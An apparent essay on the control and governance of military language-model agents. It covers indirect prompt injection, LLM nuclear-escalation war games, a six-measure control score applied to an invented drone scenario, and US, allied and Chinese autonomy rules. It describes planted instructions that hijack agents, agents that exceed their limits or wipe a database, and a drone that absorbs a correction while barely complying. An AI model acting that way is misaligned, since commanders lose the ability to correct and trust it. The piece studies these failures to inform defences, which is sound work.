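An enemy can try to control an agent built on a language model by planting instructions in the text it reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A BDI agent stores its goals and beliefs separately, and sensor readings change only its beliefs. A language model, however, receives its orders and data as one stream of text. For example, an agent summarising captured documents might come across a sentence telling AI systems to leave a certain depot out of their reports. The model should treat the sentence as part of the document, but it may obey it instead.

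In the CoAX demonstrations, the fictional state of Gao could mislead the coalition's software about where enemy forces were. When an agent is built on a language model, an enemy can also change the agent's goal by planting an instruction in text the agent will read, without breaking into a network. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a case where the command is authentic but the interpretation is manipulated.

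Developers can train models to ignore such text and can filter out known examples. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but an enemy can keep rewording the same instruction in countless ways, so a low failure rate in tests provides only limited assurance.

### How steady are a model's choices?

Researchers have used war games to study what language models choose under pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

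In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at once. Each publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, so they could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

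For anyone testing an agent, the most useful result is that models behaved differently under deadlines. Against its rivals, Claude won all six games without a time limit but only two of the six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 per cent of those with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Testers who left out deadlines would have misjudged it. But the samples are tiny, and Payne gave one of the two countries risk-taking leaders, which may explain some of the aggression.

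In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts instead of an interactive game, which let them collect far more data. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

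When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The researchers shuffled the options on each run, which may explain part of the disagreement, but an officer would not want advice to depend on the order of the options either. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

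Because of this variation, a single successful test is very weak evidence that an agent will avoid forbidden options. An agent that picks a forbidden option one time in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing one test and a 33 per cent chance of passing five in a row.

Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark shows how human leaders would have chosen in the same situations. According to Jensen and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an earlier US-China war game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave six models the same briefings and options as business students, notes that systematic comparisons with people are still scarce. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. The findings are more directly relevant to a tool like Agent Network, which helps decide what options a commander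 sees.

### Six ways to lose control

In a framework published in March 2026, Sahoo tries to give commanders a way to monitor the problems of language-model agents. Sahoo identifies six failures and gives each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | n<sub>1</sub>: 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meaning |
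| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | n<sub>2</sub>: the change in behaviour divided by the intended change, relative to a target |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's assessment | n<sub>3</sub>: 1 minus the largest gap between their levels of confidence, relative to a maximum |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | n<sub>4</sub>: the share of an "irreversibility budget" still unspent |
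| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | n<sub>5</sub>: 1 minus the time since the last confirmed update, relative to a maximum |
| Cascade severance | Agents grow suspicious of one another and the group stops responding | n<sub>6</sub>: the share of agents that respond and behave as ordered |

To calculate n<sub>4</sub>, designers score every action from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting permission to fire). The commander sets the total score an agent's actions may reach before it has to stop and ask. To check that agents still obey, the system sends them small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders.

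Sahoo claims that four of the six failures have no counterpart in traditional automation. This is doubtful, at least for belief resistance, because the "blindly committed" agent that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995 had the same fault.

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six values:

CQS = min(n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, n<sub>3</sub>, n<sub>4</sub>, n<sub>5</sub>, n<sub>6</sub>).

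Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets are frozen. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may do little more than hold position and protect themselves. Below 0.2, they carry out a preset safe action, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents cannot use reasoning to bypass them.

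### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. At minute 23, the enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target nearby, and three drones accept the data as genuine. At minute 28, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the system flags the false source for all the other drones.

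| Minute | n<sub>1</sub> | n<sub>2</sub> | n<sub>3</sub> | n<sub>4</sub> | n<sub>5</sub> | n<sub>6</sub> | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

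The drones spend about five minutes limited to reversible actions, and by minute 45 they are back to normal operations.

The arithmetic is inconsistent because the target changes. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 gives an n<sub>2</sub> of 0.92, so the target must be 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, so the target must be 0.6. With a constant target of 1, n<sub>2</sub> and the overall score would both be 0.40 at minute 28. That is the bottom of the band for reversible actions, and the whole formation would have dropped into the next band if a drone had carried out slightly less of the correction. With a constant target of 0.6, the alert for n<sub>2</sub>, which Sahoo sets at 0.6, would sound only when a drone carried out less than 36 per cent of a correction.

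Sahoo also says that the absorbed correction pushed the score down to 0.58, but n<sub>3</sub> set that figure, and the score would have been the same if the third drone had obeyed completely. Because the score is a minimum, it records only the lower value and cannot show two problems making each other worse. At minute 28, n<sub>6</sub> should have fallen to 0.875, since one drone in eight was not behaving as ordered.

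The irreversibility budget has more serious problems. A drone's remaining budget can only shrink unless the commander adds to it, which the framework allows but the scenario does not mention. Without such an addition, a drone with 71 per cent left at minute 33 could not have seen its score rise to 0.86 by minute 45. A worse problem is that once a drone has used 40 per cent of its budget, using any more takes the score below 0.6 and freezes the rest. A perfectly obedient drone with a budget of 5 could therefore use only about 2.

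Sahoo could repair these faults with different formulas, but measuring the inputs is harder. To calculate n<sub>1</sub>, someone has to measure how far the agent's understanding of an order is from what the officer meant. Before deployment, a panel can write down the intended meaning of each test order, but nobody will do that for every order in battle. If another language model estimates the distance, it may misread the order in the same way as the agent. Sahoo lists the design of this measure among the framework's limitations and accepts that all six measures need calibration on real systems.

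A high score also does not mean that the agent is right. n<sub>3</sub> falls whenever the agent and operator disagree, whichever of them is wrong. If an air-defence agent correctly identifies an airliner but its operator is convinced that the aircraft is a fighter, this framework would treat their disagreement as a loss of control over the agent, and a reset could erase the correct belief.

An enemy could also attack the score. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. But in the scenario, the enemy uses false data to restrict all eight drones at a critical moment, without needing to know any threshold. The framework is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a single number. The correction ratio looks especially promising, because testers could give real agents a thousand corrections and record how much their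 behaviour changed.

### Does judgement pass to the machine?

An agent that obeys every correction may still leave its commander with little to judge. Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued in April 2026 that some language-model agents are unfit for lethal operations even if a person approves each strike. Her main examples are agents that combine battlefield data and manage the battle.

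Building an agent on a language model moves initiative and interpretation from people to the machine. Older software prompts a human for help at points its designers have fixed, such as when confidence drops below a threshold. A language-model agent can decide whether it has enough evidence. It might send another sensor, or accept lower confidence because it has a record of tree shade changing the colour of a similar vehicle last time. Even if programmers write an explicit rule about when to ask for help, a model may interpret that rule. The agent also breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.

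People want human judgement in such decisions for reasons such as safety and the ability to hold someone responsible. Davidovic argues that for any of these purposes, the judgement must at least help to explain why the outcome occurred. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out the video that proved an alibi. The missing video explains the mistake, not the prosecutor's signature. Similarly, if an agent selects the data behind a strike, the commander's approval does little to explain the outcome.

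The best reply is that commanders have always relied on other people to select what they see. Intelligence staff discard most of what they collect, and a general who reads their two-page summary still exercises judgement. Nichols wants officers to treat agents as subordinates by testing them on real missions, stating their intent clearly and taking personal responsibility for every authority and risk. Commanders would then exercise judgement largely by deciding which agents to trust with what. Nichols's own experience comes from running dozens of agents at home as a hobby.

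This reply defeats the idea that filtering by itself removes human judgement, but it is less convincing on responsibility. A staff officer who hid an alibi could be questioned and punished, but Nichols concedes that putting an agent in a position does not make it answerable. If the commander owns the risk, everyone knows whom to blame, but that does not help anyone notice the missing video before the strike.

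Davidovic doubts that people can supervise these agents without the help of other agents, because there is too much to read. But people could check samples afterwards. If analysts reread 200 randomly chosen reports that an agent had discarded and found nothing important, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of its discarded reports were important. That would give a commander planning a strike over several days reasonable grounds for trusting the agent. The grounds would be much weaker for a commander choosing among options that appeared seconds ago, particularly if the enemy had planted text to hide one crucial report. Davidovic's argument is strongest in this second case, which is close to what the Pentagon wants from Agent Network.

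She considers a ban unrealistic. Among other measures, she recommends limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and controls that don't rely on a language model to interpret them.

### Permission limits outside the model

Ordinary software placed between the model and its tools can provide such controls. When the model requests to send a message, a separate program checks the request against the rules, as the enforcers in KAoS did. A planted instruction may change what the agent requests, but it cannot change the rules, because the checking program does not take instructions from the text.

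Limits that exist only as instructions to the model are much weaker than limits enforced outside it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their limits during evaluations, and some acted on outside organisations' systems. Designers therefore have to assume that an agent may look for a way round a restriction, and they have to put checks on every route from the agent to the outside world.

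Simple permissions can prevent serious damage. An AI entrepreneur told Defense One about a company whose agent had wiped a live database. Read-only access would have prevented this. Permission to run code is much harder to control, because it can amount to permission to do nearly everything else. The computer itself then has to limit the agent, as the Aroma virtual machine did with Gao's agent.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what AI security needs most, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and the paper calls for permissions that are "granular and governable by policy". The KAoS developers were building something close to this more than twenty years earlier. The ranking is a matter of opinion, and one of the paper's authors co-founded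 a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

The newer limits share the weaknesses of the older ones, including that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Sahoo's budget is one way to address this, and it also covers groups. The eight drones have budgets of 5 each, or 40 in all, but together they may use only 25. To enforce the shared limit, the drones must pool their counts, which jamming could prevent.

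Planted instructions let an enemy use an agent's legitimate permissions, a problem that KAoS did not face in this form. An agent allowed to read captured documents and send drones to look at a place could be tricked into sending them to the wrong valley, and every step would pass the checks. A rule based on past events, like those Janicke and colleagues wrote for a simulated platoon, could withdraw the permission to direct drones as soon as the agent has read anything from outside.

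That rule would also make an intelligence agent much less useful, since reading enemy documents is its job. Designers can instead divide the work between two agents. The first reads the documents and fills in a form with fixed fields for place, date and number of vehicles. The second, which never sees the documents, uses the form to decide where to send the drones. The enemy can still get a false number into the form but can't use it to pass an order to the second agent.

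## What do official rules require, and are they carried out?

The main US rule on military autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons. It therefore does not require anyone to divide an intelligence agent in two, even though doing so keeps enemy text away from the software that directs drones. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 original.

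### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile sent against the tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to search a valley for any tank of a given model, it is being used as an autonomous weapon.

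The directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time the shot, provided that the operator decides what to attack. It sets no minimum time for that decision, so an operator who approves fifty targets a day from a list compiled by software has formally selected all of them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

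Designers of both types of weapon must make it possible for people to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities left from 2012. Some vagueness is useful, because a naval gun that must react in five seconds leaves no time for the kind of review that a planned air strike allows. But it also makes it hard to show that a weapon fails the test.

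The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive in 2023, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials and think tanks often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted him as telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The misunderstanding persisted in June 2026, when a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The confusion may come partly from labels, since a Congressional Research Service primer uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, only one of the types the directive allows.

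Other, more specific clauses require a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request operator input before continuing. A commander could meet this requirement by setting the period and area carefully before launch, without approving every shot. Operators must also be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

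### Testing and senior review

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification, validation and realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected emergent behaviour and, after software changes, check that critical safety features still work. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It calls on developers to minimise failures, and its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

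Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, they check the design's limits on time and area, its risks to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results, a completed legal review, adequate training, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

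An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a learned system that engineers retrain every few weeks. Each change may be too small to trigger a review, even if twenty of them together produce a very different weapon.

The directive exempts several groups of weapons from senior review and leaves other systems out entirely.

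| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | Yes |
| Missile fired at tanks an operator has chosen | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Yes | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Cyber-defence agent | No | No |
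| Software that recommends targets to a person | Disputed | Not at present |

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons is reasonable when there are only seconds to respond. But it appears to cover systems like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Such systems still need testing and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive review by the three senior officials. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a different part of the directive, so a weapon must still be tested before commanders receive it.

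### Agents that are not weapons

The directive leaves out most of the agents the US military uses, including office agents on GenAI.mil, logistics planners and unarmed drones. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces.

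These agents are still subject to other rules. The department's five ethical principles of 2020 apply to its AI in general, and one of them, "governable", calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a newer instruction has, since 8 September, required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input". The review requirement could matter for weapons too, because without it an agent might rewrite part of the monitor meant to restrain it.

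The broadest rule is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order issued on 5 June. It requires all AI in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. This standard applies to office agents as well as missiles. However, the order does not require anything like the senior review, in which named officials must examine the evidence and can refuse approval.

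### The directive in late 2026

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one.

Congress may settle part of the matter by law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into statute and ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that people can supervise and stop these systems, that the systems record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and that the department keep a database of failures and near misses. The association sees this as an attempt to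 spell out what human judgement means, whereas NOTUS reported that the bill does not describe what that judgement would look like. Both are right, because the bill lists features that a system must have but does not set how long a person must spend on a decision or what that person must know.

Another dispute is over what counts as a weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the lethal decision increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, though people still think of an autonomous weapon as something that flies and explodes. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in software that commands one.

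This follows the directive's own logic, but the two researchers go further and would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Their wording would cover a tool like Agent Network, which the narrower wording excludes as long as a person approves each strike, and might also cover a logistics agent that decides which battery receives missiles. Three senior officials could not seriously review hundreds of thousands of agents. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to starting again. A workable update might cover software that chooses or ranks targets, and require testing for all of it but senior review only where no person makes the final selection.

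### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including the planning and office agents that the American directive leaves out. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI, and project teams to assess ethical and technical risks throughout a system's life. Since 2022, British policy has also opposed weapon systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

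NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The governability principle closely resembles the American one and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. But the alliance cannot stop a member from fielding a weapon. In a joint operation, a commander may receive targets from an ally's agent with only the ally's word that the agent follows the same principles.

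China's position sounds stricter than it is. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper then distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from "unacceptable" ones, which it described by five features: they are lethal, no person controls them at any point in their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding a stop command is enough to make it acceptable, even if jamming would block the command.

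Under all four positions, people should remain responsible and be able to stop a system. None of them commits a government to letting outsiders check whether a particular weapon complies.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

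This is more than earlier meetings achieved, because a group with a deadline to write rules has less room to keep debating whether rules are needed, but it does not yet restrict any weapon. The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a text or weaken it until it forbids little. How the rules define an autonomous weapon will probably matter as much as whether they are binding. A binding treaty that used China's five-feature definition would restrict less than a voluntary code that covered every weapon able to choose its own targets.

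### Does anyone carry out the American rules?

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its senior review. Lawfare recounts that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. In October 2023, nine months after the revised directive took effect, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of reviewed weapons would help an enemy prepare. But the silence leaves open whether the review is strict, whether exemptions mean that almost no weapon needs it, or whether officials avoid it. Publishing only the number of weapons approved, refused and waived each year would reveal very little and rule out some of these possibilities.

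The evidence is better for the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its findings on 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI plan, 29 (45 per cent) were still incomplete in April, almost four years after the plan was issued. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that staff had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

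The count is a limited measure because it gives a minor guidance note the same weight as a testing standard. The auditors also did not find that any particular weapon was unsafe. But the result still matters for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in them to be consistent with this same plan, and reviewers can't apply standards that are unfinished.

The Pentagon has also shrunk the office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports separately from the programmes that buy weapons, so its staff have less reason to want a good result. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended the office's use of contractors, saying the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding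 by two-thirds.

Duplication is a fair complaint if the services test their own weapons well, but Directive 3000.09 gives this office work that nobody else is in a position to do impartially, including approving test plans for major programmes and setting standards for the data they collect after fielding. The Senate's draft bill would also have the office confirm that autonomous systems work against adaptive opponents. These systems take more effort to test than older weapons because each major software change can require more tests. With half the staff, the office will probably examine fewer systems or examine each one less closely.

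### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Money and senior officials' attention have gone mainly to fielding autonomous systems. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. In July, Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for buying unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) describes in *Under new management*.

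Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memorandum of 30 November the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but under the memorandum the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces rapidly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy things worth more than the drones used against them. The published wording does not mention testing or control.

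A single command could still improve control. At present, an army unit and a navy unit may use similar drones with different training, and neither may hear about the other's accidents. One headquarters could set common limits and collect the failure reports that the Senate wants. The directive also requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons only in ways for which they have been tested and approved. But superiors may judge the command by how many drones it fields, while the offices that might slow it down are understaffed. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing autonomous-warfare group started with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request is for about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

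### Can a supplier set limits?

Companies that supply AI can also try to limit its use. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. These included labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

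Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to attack targets without a person involved, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that troops cannot depend on a tool whose maker may withdraw it. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive can affect its use.

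A promise to obey the law and department policy does not give Anthropic the restriction it wanted, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The Pentagon has a strong case against a remote off switch, which could fail at the worst moment or be used by an enemy who broke into the supplier's network. That case does not apply to a contract clause, which cannot switch anything off in the middle of a battle. The department's better argument against such clauses is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But whoever makes the final decision, a supplier that knows where its model fails has information that commanders need.

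In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled the underlying question. The White House then took the Pentagon's side in NSPM-11. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, people largely see this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Claude is still absent from GenAI.mil, and other suppliers now know that refusing the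 Pentagon may have similar consequences for them.

Because unapproved changes are banned, a supplier that discovers that planted text can take over its model must tell the government and wait for permission before repairing the model. The ban protects troops from surprise changes, but it also delays the repair unless approval is fast.

### Is speed a safety need?

Officials do not present their policy as a choice of speed over safety. NSPM-11 blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and describes rivals who deploy autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. On this view, soldiers who wait for a perfect system face an enemy who already has an adequate one, and the delay causes deaths that no test report records. Robots can also take people out of danger. Bondar and Mande mention that 155 aircraft took part in rescuing the two-person crew of an F-15E shot down over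 Iran in April 2026. They add that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine.

The paper's evidence about Russia is less firm than this suggests. It says both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is the closest. If the second statement is right, the United States is racing against a capability that nobody has quite fielded yet. The paper's proposal is also milder than the policy it might seem to support. It calls for earlier and more frequent testing, with the military experimenting now in its own exercises and building careful evaluation around the software.

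Critics doubt that the safeguards will survive the rush to adopt AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the department might change its policy without thinking through the consequences, and that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. NOTUS also reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Faster software would have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same data.

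The officials' case is strongest for defensive systems and for machines that replace people in dangerous jobs, where delay is clearly harmful and a mistake usually destroys equipment. It is weaker for tools that multiply the number of strikes, and it does not explain the cuts to testing. A small team of testers delays weapons that a larger team could examine at once, so a department that wanted both speed and safety would hire more testers. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the GAO gave the Pentagon 13 recommendations on testing and evaluation that were meant to get weapons to troops faster.
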